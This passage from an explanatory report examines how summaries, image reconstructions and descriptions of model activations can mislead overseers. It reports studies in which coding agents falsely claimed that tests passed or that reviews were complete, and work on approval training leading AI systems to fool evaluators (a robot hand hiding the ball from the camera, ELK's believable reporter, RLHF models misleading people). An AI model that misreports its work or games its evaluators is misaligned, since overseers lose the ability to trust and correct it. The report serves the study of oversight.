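|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

With the abstracts' own 20% subtracted, the overall rate of overgeneralization ranged from −1% for Claude 2 to 73% for LLaMA 3.3. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, although none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

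Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common in five of the six that received both requests. Across all the tests, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they didn't test this explanation. They tried only one wording, and an instruction to keep every dose, date and population might work better. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls the randomness of the output) from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

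Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the experts' summaries had been broad, for example, that ratio would imply about 68% for the models, a little over twice the experts' share. The models differed widely, and their separate results imply odds ratios of about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

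This is strong evidence that these models changed the form of researchers' conclusions, but it doesn't show how many of the changes would mislead anyone. Both changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" and turning a 26-week trial into a general endorsement counted as overgeneralizations. The human comparison was also demanding, since experts write *Journal Watch* summaries for other experts, and a press office might have done worse.

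A summary can also be faithful to an abstract that overstates the study. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluations generalize from a particular model to AI as a whole. An overseer who asks for a summary of 50 abstracts may therefore receive conclusions that lost some qualifiers in the abstract and more in the summary.

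The ten models are now old, and later studies have mostly measured other errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers with experts' answers to questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers each, but the study recorded 67 omissions for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models also often included accurate information that the experts had left out. Omissions may therefore remain common even if inventions become rare.

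### How people read an unqualified sentence

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how readers interpret generics. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses from each of two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The people and chatbots rated 18 research conclusions, of which six were generics, six were in the past tense and six had a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). One five-point scale was for rating how broadly each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people."

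For generics, psychologists' ratings on this scale were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's 0.53 points higher. So even if a summary repeats a researcher's sentence word for word, a reader can draw a broader conclusion than the researcher intended. Experts from other fields didn't differ clearly from laypeople, though that group was small. An overseer with a doctorate in engineering may well read a medical summary as a layperson would.

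The differences are modest, and the study didn't establish the correct rating for each conclusion, so it can't show that the laypeople were wrong. Some participants may also have rated how broad the sentence sounded without believing it applied that widely.

Changing the wording can partly fix this. Across all groups, people rated a conclusion written in the past tense 0.36 points lower on how widely it applied, and slightly higher on credibility. Hedging lowered both ratings. When the researchers asked how best to report a result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic wording, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording 52% of the time. A developer who wants cautious summaries can't assume that a model's default style will match what readers prefer.

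### Reports that agents write about their own work

An AI agent often summarizes a record it created itself. Two studies examined these summaries using SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between software developers and coding agents.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agents' final messages with logs of what they had done. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. This low coverage is not necessarily a problem, because many actions are routine, such as opening a file, and a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. More worryingly, some reports stated that all tests had passed when the agent had run none. When an agent had departed far from its plan, the sequence of steps in its report usually matched the plan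 better than the actual work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them:

| Type of error | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported actions, numbers or test results | 13.3% |
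| Unsupported causes or incorrect technical rules | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

Some claims belonged to more than one type. In one case, an agent reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy," but the healthy result came from the previous version of the software. This kind of error is hard to notice because the evidence is real but concerns the wrong thing. The classification covers only errors that users caught, so it may underrepresent subtler types.

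Newer agents make similar errors. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, collections of files to review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The reports from those 774 runs divided as follows:

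- 409 claimed a complete review.
- 213 didn't mention the gap.
- 152 admitted it.

The team had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. A reader who believed a false claim that the review was complete would therefore have taken the lack of a reported defect as evidence that there was none. The team chose large, complex collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to everyday tasks.

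### Support and coverage

Support and coverage measure how well a summary represents its source. Support is the share of the summary's claims that the source backs up. Coverage is the share of the decision-relevant facts that the summary includes.

Suppose an agent investigates a gas alert for the invented pipeline company and leaves a record with 400 entries. Its summary makes 12 claims, and the record supports 11 of them. The other claim, that no maintenance was under way, is unsupported because the agent never opened the maintenance log. Before seeing the summary, a specialist reads the whole record and lists 20 facts that could affect whether to send a crew.

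| Subject | Relevant facts | Facts in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of gas | 6 | 5 |
| Location and wind | 5 | 4 |
| Missing or faulty data | 5 | 1 |
| Checks that the agent made or skipped | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

The two scores are

support = 11/12 ≈ 92%

coverage = 11/20 = 55%.

Support and coverage can differ this much because they have different denominators. Support measures only the claims the agent wrote, so the nine missing facts can't lower it. Removing the false claim would raise support to 100% and leave coverage at 55%. A summary consisting of one true claim could have 100% support and 5% coverage.

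A supported claim can still mislead if the summary leaves out relevant facts. Suppose a summary correctly says that no ground sensor recorded raised methane, but omits that the nearest sensor was offline all night. The claim would seem to be a good reason to dismiss the alert, but with that sensor offline it is a very weak one.

An overseer deciding whether to dismiss an alert needs coverage more than support, because they can look up a doubtful claim but won't know to look up a fact the summary leaves out. Support still matters, since the false claim about maintenance could by itself lead to a bad decision. Coverage should also be measured with a limit on summary length, because a copy of all 400 entries would score 100% without helping the overseer.

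Some facts matter more than others, so a tester can give fact *i* a weight wᵢ:

weighted coverage = (sum of wᵢ for the facts in the summary) / (sum of wᵢ for all the facts).

If two of the missing facts could each reverse the decision, and each counts ten times as much as any other fact, weighted coverage is 11/38, or 29%.

Software can already check fairly well whether the record supports a claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found 60% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Results depend heavily on the checker, though. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model that judged 67% of 99 claims to be supported, while a person who read the same logs accepted only 36%. Coverage is harder to automate because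 someone has to decide which facts matter. A company could have specialists do this for a small random sample of cases and use the results to judge the summarizer as a whole.

### What summaries do for human reviewers

There is little direct evidence on whether summaries of agents' records help people find errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes significant gaps in research on overseeing AI, much of which uses artificial tasks. A few small experiments compare ways of presenting a record.

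The most relevant results come from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers from an agent that searches the web, and each answer came with one of three summaries. The table covers only the agent's wrong answers.

| Summary | Wrong answers not accepted as correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
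| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Prose with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, and each format came with different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative. They often approved a wrong answer because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows that process but not the mistakes within each step.

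The team then added highlighting, a linked checklist and a list of assumptions to the full record, and tested this version on 12 new people. They judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary record, a difference of two answers out of 48. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, compared with 271. But when they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6. A clearer summary may save time without preventing many mistakes, and it could make the remaining mistakes harder to correct.

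These results may even overstate how well the design works, because the researchers wrote the checklists and links by hand. However, they copied the agent's errors, so if the record wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist did too.

In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people found information in agents' records faster with a new interface, saving 59 seconds on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about what it had produced. This tested looking things up, which is easier than noticing an unexpected fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured fault-finding but didn't compare different summaries. Its 36 participants fixed hidden defects in only 28 of 71 coding tasks. All these experiments involved coding or web research, so it is uncertain how far they apply to someone reading a summary of a sensor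 log.

### Choosing what a summary contains

An agent writing free prose can easily leave out a subject without the reader noticing. Fixed fields, such as "hours without data" and "checks not made," would make the omission obvious. But an agent can fill in a field incorrectly. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to report how it had scoped its review, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Software should therefore fill in whatever it can count from the record, such as files opened, tests run and sensors offline. The form also needs a space for anything unexpected, because its designer can't foresee every important fact.

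Links to source passages let an overseer check a claim in seconds. They don't help the overseer find omissions, because they lead only to passages that the summarizer chose. They can also make people too trusting. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants approved wrong answers because they saw evidence attached. For a claim such as "all tests pass," the link should lead to the test results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about outcomes when the log contains no check of those outcomes.

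A statement of uncertainty is most useful when it includes the reason. An overseer can do little with "There might be a leak", and many of Peters and colleagues' participants found "might" too vague. If the summary reads "The nearest sensor was offline, so a small leak there would not appear", the overseer knows what to check. Guesses are also worth stating. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to work out the savings from an aquarium pass, the agent guessed the child's ticket price in six cases, and only three of those people noticed. Listing the guess as an assumption would at least have shown it to all six.

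Random excerpts from the original are the only one of these choices that doesn't depend on the summarizer's judgment, but they usually miss rare facts. If five of the 400 entries in the pipeline record show that the sensor was offline, 20 random entries have only about a 23% chance of including one. For a known kind of problem, searching the record for words such as "offline" would work better. Random excerpts are more useful over many cases. If a summarizer made a similar omission in ten reports, 20 excerpts from each record would have a 92% chance of exposing it at least once.

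## When a trained model or algorithm fills in the picture

A network of radio telescopes or a fast medical scan can collect too little data to determine a picture. Software then fills the gaps using assumptions, and the finished picture usually doesn't show which parts came from the data.

### Why many images fit the same measurements

Suppose an instrument looks at a row of four pixels but takes only two measurements. The first is the total brightness, which is 20. The second is the brightness of pixels 1 and 3 minus that of pixels 2 and 4, which is 0. All of these images fit both measurements exactly:

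| Image | An assumption that favors it |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Neighboring pixels are similar |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Most of the light comes from the center |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | Most of the light comes from the left |

Bayes' rule describes the choice among them:

p(image | data) ∝ p(data | image) × p(image).

The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the image were true. The second, the prior, is how plausible the image was before anyone took the measurements. All three images have the same likelihood, so checking them against the data won't help an overseer choose between them, and any preference for one must come from the prior.

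Some priors are uncontroversial. For example, brightness can't be negative, which rules out the image 15, 5, −5, 5 even though it also fits the measurements. A preference for light in the center is much riskier. A trained network also gets a prior from its training images, but nobody has written it down.

### How astronomers made the black hole image

In April 2019, the Event Horizon Telescope, an international network of radio observatories, published the first image of a black hole's shadow, from the galaxy M87. The image shows a dark center surrounded by an orange ring about 40 microarcseconds wide, roughly the width of two human hairs seen from 1,000 kilometers away.

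No single telescope on Earth could see anything that small, so the astronomers combined signals from several. Each pair of telescopes measures

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy,

where I is the brightness of the sky and (u, v) is the separation of the two telescopes in wavelengths. In effect, each pair measures how strongly the image contains stripes of one width and direction. Telescopes that are farther apart measure narrower stripes. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimeters, two telescopes an Earth's diameter apart would measure stripes about 21 microarcseconds wide, half the width of the ring.

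Seven of the network's telescopes, at five sites, could observe M87 in 2017. Five sites give only ten separations at any moment. These change as the Earth turns, but most stripes still go unmeasured. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) acknowledges in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* that images made from such data are not unique and always require further assumptions.

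*Coloring Black Holes* (Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen, 2026) examines those assumptions using the collaboration's papers and published software. The astronomers used two kinds of algorithm. The older kind, CLEAN, dates from 1974 and treats the sky as a collection of points. It finds the brightest point in a rough image, subtracts the pattern the telescopes would produce from a single point there, and repeats. The newer kind searches for an image that fits the data and also scores well on chosen properties, such as smoothness or having few bright pixels.

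The astronomers worried that they would find a ring only because they expected one. They practiced on simulated data without knowing what the original pictures showed, and one of the pictures was a snowman. Four teams then made images of M87 separately, two with each kind of algorithm, and all four found a ring.

The teams were less independent than this suggests. They couldn't see one another's images, but a website showed them how similar the images were, and they could adjust their settings as often as they liked. A team with a low similarity score could therefore have made its image more like the others.

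In a second stage, the astronomers chose settings by testing them on simulated data from known shapes, including rings, crescents, filled disks and pairs of points. A good setting had to show a disk as a disk, so the test checked for invented rings. For one program, they tried 37,500 combinations of settings and kept the 1,572 (about 4%) that did well enough. In the best combination, a preference for images resembling a round blur, with most of the light near the center, had 100 times the weight of the other preferences.

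Three programs each produced a final image using their best settings, and the collaboration published the average of the three. According to Ochigame and colleagues, the historian Peter Galison, who worked with the collaboration, gave three reasons for averaging. It reduced the quirks of any one program, let the astronomers compare the result with each original, and kept any team from feeling left out.

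Averaging also hides the programs' disagreement from a viewer who sees only the average. If three images each have one spot of brightness 90, but in different places along the ring, the average has three spots of brightness 30, a pattern that none of the originals contained.

The collaboration also had to choose the image's colors, since radio waves have no visible color. Its programmers had made 196 color scales of their own, but they chose a version of an existing scale that runs from black through red and yellow to white, partly because people associate those colors with heat. Some members preferred blue, since the hottest flames are blue. The black background and wide format made the result look more like a photograph, and at the press conference the project's director said they had "taken a picture" of a black hole.

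Ochigame and colleagues rightly argue that the most valuable evidence is the limited variation among the images, not the single image that became famous. One image can't show how much it depends on its settings. If a ring persists through 1,572 settings, it can't be due to a lucky choice of one. But the variation covers only the choices that someone tried, and the images could all share the same error, as repeated t-SNE maps can.

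### The dispute over the ring

In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022), Miyoshi, Kato and Makino argue that the ring is an artifact of gaps in the data and a narrow field of view (the area in which the software is allowed to place light). When they ran the collaboration's CLEAN program without its usual limit on that area, the ring disappeared. The collaboration had warned in its own paper that a badly chosen field of view can produce false structure.

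The collaboration replied that several other teams had found the ring, that it appears with a wide range of fields of view, and that the critics had misunderstood the data. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) objected in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* that some of those teams had used the collaboration's software or had started from a ring. One of the teams, Carilli and Thyagarajan, had obtained a ring when they started from a ring or a disk, but not when they started from a single point.

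The critics' most serious objection was that the simple simulated shapes used to choose the settings were all about 70 microarcseconds across or less. Settings that do well on small shapes might fail on a larger source, and the critics asked the collaboration to test this.

The critics' own image had a weakness too. A follow-up with the same main title, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), concedes that no independent observation had shown the structure they found. The case for it had therefore rested only on a better fit to the data, and as the four-pixel example shows, a good fit isn't enough to determine which image is right.

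Later work favors the ring. *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* (2025) used a prior weighted toward a ring to reconstruct images from simulated telescope data of other shapes. The method still recovered shapes that weren't rings, so the 2017 data contain enough information to correct a mistaken prior of that kind. *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations* (2025) reports that different imaging methods agreed closely on the structure in each of three years.

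Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026) addressed the field of view in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*. The critics had cited Thyagarajan's earlier images in their support. The team used only combinations of measurements that cancel errors at individual telescopes. For example, air above telescope A may shift the timing of its signal. The shift adds to the measurement between A and B and subtracts from the one between C and A, so it vanishes from the sum around the triangle ABC.

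Lai and colleagues then trained a generative model on pictures unrelated to astronomy, so its training did not specifically favor images of black holes. The critics had predicted that a single elongated spot would fit the data better than a ring in fields of view wider than 120 microarcseconds. Lai and colleagues used widths of 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds, and with the best data from 2017, 2018 and 2021, the model produced a ring at all three. The average diameter across all the observations was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds.

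The ring was sometimes less clear in weaker data, including the April 5, 2017 data that the critics had used to show the effect of the field of view. Lai and colleagues suggest that poor coverage caused that effect. This answers the main objection well, but they also combined many generated images into one median image, which can hide variation just as an average can.

They also found that the ring's diameter and orientation were fairly stable across methods, but its thickness and the darkness of its center depended heavily on the method. A viewer can't see this difference in reliability, because the published image shows all four equally clearly.

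The two sides still disagree about data access. The telescopes recorded petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and the collaboration at first released only a few megabytes of processed data. In 2022 it released much larger files that it described as raw data, but the critics wanted data with less processing. In 2024, the same critics challenged the collaboration's image of the black hole at the center of the Milky Way. According to heise online's *Allegedly faulty image of Sagittarius A*, the collaboration rejected that criticism too.

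### When the prior leaves out something real

A prior can remove real features as well as add false ones. In 2023, four members of the collaboration published a sharper version of the M87 image. Their program, PRIMO, filled gaps in the data with patterns it had learned from simulations of black holes. Ochigame and colleagues point out that the 2019 tests had used simulations only to choose settings, while PRIMO copied patterns from them into the picture. If the simulations are wrong, the picture will probably be wrong in the same way. The picture is also weak evidence that the simulations are right.

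Wang and Bouman (2026) found a possible example of a missing feature. In *When the Prior Is Wrong*, they describe a generative model trained on similar simulations. They then trained a second model on a family of altered simulations, in which a number *a* controls how much extra light appears outside the ring. For each value of *a*, they calculated how well the altered prior explains the data:

p(a | data) ∝ p(data | a) × p(a).

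If the original simulations were adequate, values of *a* near zero should do best. The best values for the observations from April 5 and 6 were larger than those for most simulated observations. The extra light appeared southwest of the ring on all four days of observation, and the model trained on ordinary simulations had left it out.

The light could come from material flowing out of the black hole in a jet, but Wang and Bouman acknowledge that other errors in the simulations could explain the mismatch. They also tested whether the ring might be slightly oval and got no clear answer, because the telescopes are insensitive to that change. Their method is useful for an overseer who has a particular suspicion about a picture, but it can't find an error that nobody thought to include.

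### Networks that produce familiar-looking images

Pathologists usually add chemical dyes to a thin slice of tissue to make its structures visible, so they know what stained tissue looks like. In virtual staining, a neural network predicts the stained image from a picture of undyed tissue, which saves time and leaves the slice available for other tests.

*Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025) applied this to thyroid tissue, to help pathologists see whether a tumor has entered blood vessels. The network converts the tissue's natural fluorescence into three images. One imitates a common general-purpose stain, and the other two imitate stains for proteins found in surface-lining cells and in blood vessel cells. Three pathologists judged 85 pairs of real and virtual images in random order, without knowing which were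 real.

This prevents pathologists from favoring the real stain, but two images can look equally good and still show a particular cell differently. A chemical stain reacts with the protein, while the network must infer the protein from fluorescence. If two cells have the same fluorescence but only one contains the protein, the network has no basis for coloring them differently. It might draw a convincing blood vessel in the wrong place, and the diagnosis depends on where the vessels are.

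Pathologists can miss such errors. Luzhe Huang and colleagues (2024) built a detector for them in *Autonomous quality and hallucination assessment for virtual tissue staining and digital pathology*. The detector distinguished acceptable from unacceptable virtual stains with 99.8% accuracy, without using the real stain for comparison. It also outperformed pathologists at identifying realistic images with invented detail. The accuracy figure comes from the team's own test images, so a hospital with different tissue or microscopes would need to measure the accuracy again.

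*On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* (2025) cites that detector and another from 2024, which looks for signs of invented detail in the staining network's internal activity. The second detector's developers found that networks that produce less invented detail don't necessarily make it easier to detect. A hospital should therefore ask both how often the network invents detail and what share of that detail the detector catches.

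Medical scanners can also use neural networks to make images from fewer measurements, which shortens the scan. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, Antun and colleagues (2020) tested such networks and found that changes almost too small to see sometimes produced severe false structures. When they added small details such as lettering to the original images, some networks blurred or removed them. A small tumor could disappear in the same way, leaving an image that appears to show healthy tissue.

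Satellite radar works through clouds and at night, but it doesn't record color. A network that turns radar into photograph-like pictures has to infer colors from similar places in its training data. It may color a field green because most fields with that texture were green, even if this one has dried out. The green looks natural, so it could mislead an overseer checking for drought.

Nobody can give a single rate of invented detail for these uses. *CHEM* (2025) proposes a way to measure invented detail and notes that researchers have no agreed framework for detecting or counting it. One study might count every false cell while another counts only images whose false details would change a diagnosis, so their rates wouldn't be comparable.

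### Describing a model's internal activity in words

Language models can also fill in details missing from the data when they translate numbers into words. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far and influence what the model writes next. People can't read activations, so researchers train a second language model to describe them.

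Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such models Activation Oracles in *Activation Oracles*. An Activation Oracle receives activations from the first model, here called the target, and answers questions about them in ordinary language. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training has three parts:

- answering conversational questions about activations
- answering yes-or-no classification questions
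- predicting the words that came before or after the text that produced the activations

Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods when tested on uncovering problems in other models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies problems with the conversational data and the word-prediction task, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers of the target model.

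These training tasks need known answers, which researchers usually take from the input text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method trains two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into words, and the reconstructor turns the words back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The team measures success as

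1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

The verbalizer produced nonsense at first, so the team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarize the text that led to each activation. They then trained the verbalizer to produce those summaries and the reconstructor to take them as input. This gave a score of about 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

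The verbalizer's descriptions helped solve a problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a likely non-native English speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The team could then confirm this cause without relying on the descriptions.

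In another test, the model had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, then converted both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time, often to "mouse" or "house."

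This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read "rabbit" from the activation, because anyone who saw the line about the carrot might have guessed the word.

### Could the description come from the input alone?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for that kind of guessing by comparing two earlier methods with a simple control. LIT trains the describing model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training. The control received the original text instead of activations. All three answered factual questions, such as which currency a country uses.

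| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Using the text alone matched or beat both methods on average, so a high score on these questions is not evidence that a method reveals information stored in the target. The describing model might recover the country's name from the activation and then answer from what it learned in training.

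The team separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with made-up names, countries and favorite foods, and training only the target on their biographies. The target learned these facts, but both description methods scored 0% on questions about them. In a milder version, the invented people had realistic names but shuffled details, so a name no longer suggested a country. The descriptions fit the stereotypes associated with the names better than the shuffled details the target had learned.

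The team then taught the facts to the describing model instead of the target. A faithful description should have contained none of them, but the two methods still gave the "correct" answer 12–50% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. Even so, the describing model was supplying details about people the target had never learned about.

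These experiments used fairly small models and older methods, so they don't show that Activation Oracles or Anthropic's method would do as badly. Tests of newer methods should use the same controls. For example, if an overseer wants to know whether a model has secretly recognized a test, a describer that sees only the conversation should also guess. The description from activations adds evidence only where it is more accurate than that guess.

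### False descriptions that still pass training

Anthropic's method rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often got the general theme right and the details wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighboring words were more likely to be true.

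*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the team's accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.6: 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named people or things, and 24% for claims about details. These percentages measure whether the claims agree with the text. They can't measure whether a claim that fits the text also describes what the model was doing with it, because nobody knows the correct description of the model's internal activity.

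The same article describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones and then trained the pair as usual.

| Initial summaries | Final reconstruction score | Accurate claims before final training | Accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

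The two versions had nearly the same reconstruction score, even though almost everything in the second was false. Training also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate. The scores were probably close because a few true words contain most of the information. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a version trained only on the paragraph about that word scored 0.67.

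Training removed some useless content. When every initial summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps, because it carried no information about the activation and took up limited space. But a false detail can survive if it varies with the text, because the reconstructor can learn to use it as a code.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tries to prevent this by adding a reward for names that appear in the text. On one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, this made the names more accurate without losing the information needed for reconstruction. The reward depends only on exact matches, so it doesn't measure whether a correctly named person mattered in the model's computation. It might also discourage true descriptions of something the model represented internally but the text never mentioned, which is what an overseer would most like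 to learn.

### What training on approval rewards

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgments instead of a fixed measure of success. In a common method, people compare pairs of results, and a second model learns a score R that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If A scores two points higher than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the system to produce results with high scores.

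Researchers at OpenAI described a simple failure of this method in 2017. They were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The simulation contained the ball's exact position, but the judges saw only a flat image with few clues to depth. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

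Some of the hand's early movements happened to look like a grasp, people preferred them, and training made them more common. This did not require the system controlling the hand to understand the camera or intend to fool anyone.

### A truthful reporter and a believable one

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems trustworthy, examined a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the paper's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the people would see nothing wrong, even though the AI system might represent the theft internally.

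The developers therefore train a reporter, a model that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training could produce either of two reporters:

- One translates what the system represents and says whether the diamond is there.
- The other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and says that.

The two reporters give the same answer whenever people can see what happened, and developers can label only those cases with confidence. Both could therefore get a perfect score in training, then give different answers for the first time when a thief fools the camera.

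Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and are fooled in 20 of them. The truthful reporter matches 98% of the labels and the believable reporter matches all of them, so training favors the believable one. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

The center considered many remedies and looked for a way each could fail. One remedy is to favor simpler reporters, in the hope that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person. This could fail if the system represents the world in a way that is very hard to translate into human terms, because imitating a person could then be the simpler task. The counterexamples show that a reporter that gives good answers on cases people can check could still be the believable reporter, but they don't show that training will usually produce it.

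### When evaluators see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works out what approval training does when people see only part of a situation. Let J be the average true value of a system's behavior and J_obs the average value that people assign to it. People overestimate the value in some cases and underestimate it in others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

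J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training raises J_obs. It can do this by improving the behavior, but also by increasing E⁺ or reducing E⁻. The paper calls the first of these deceptive inflation if it raises people's ratings, and the second overjustification if it lowers the true value. Suppose a software agent could behave in three ways:

| Behavior | True value J | Overestimate E⁺ | Underestimate E⁻ | Value people see |
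|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes good repairs quietly | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Makes poor repairs and hides error messages | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Makes fair repairs and spends time proving they work | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Training would select the agent that hides error messages. If the developers prevented that, training would select the agent that spends too much time on proof, even though the quiet agent does the best work.

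The paper proves that one of these two problems must occur whenever the behavior people rate highest isn't truly the best and the truly best behavior isn't rated highest. This follows from the equation, because if J falls while J_obs rises, E⁺ − E⁻ must have risen, so people either overestimate more or underestimate less. The result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Wen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had a few minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or programs written to solve a problem. Approval training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

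The trained models sometimes invented evidence for an answer, or wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The time limit probably led people to make more errors when checking this work. But many overseers also work under time pressure, and a system that learns from their approval will learn from their mistakes.

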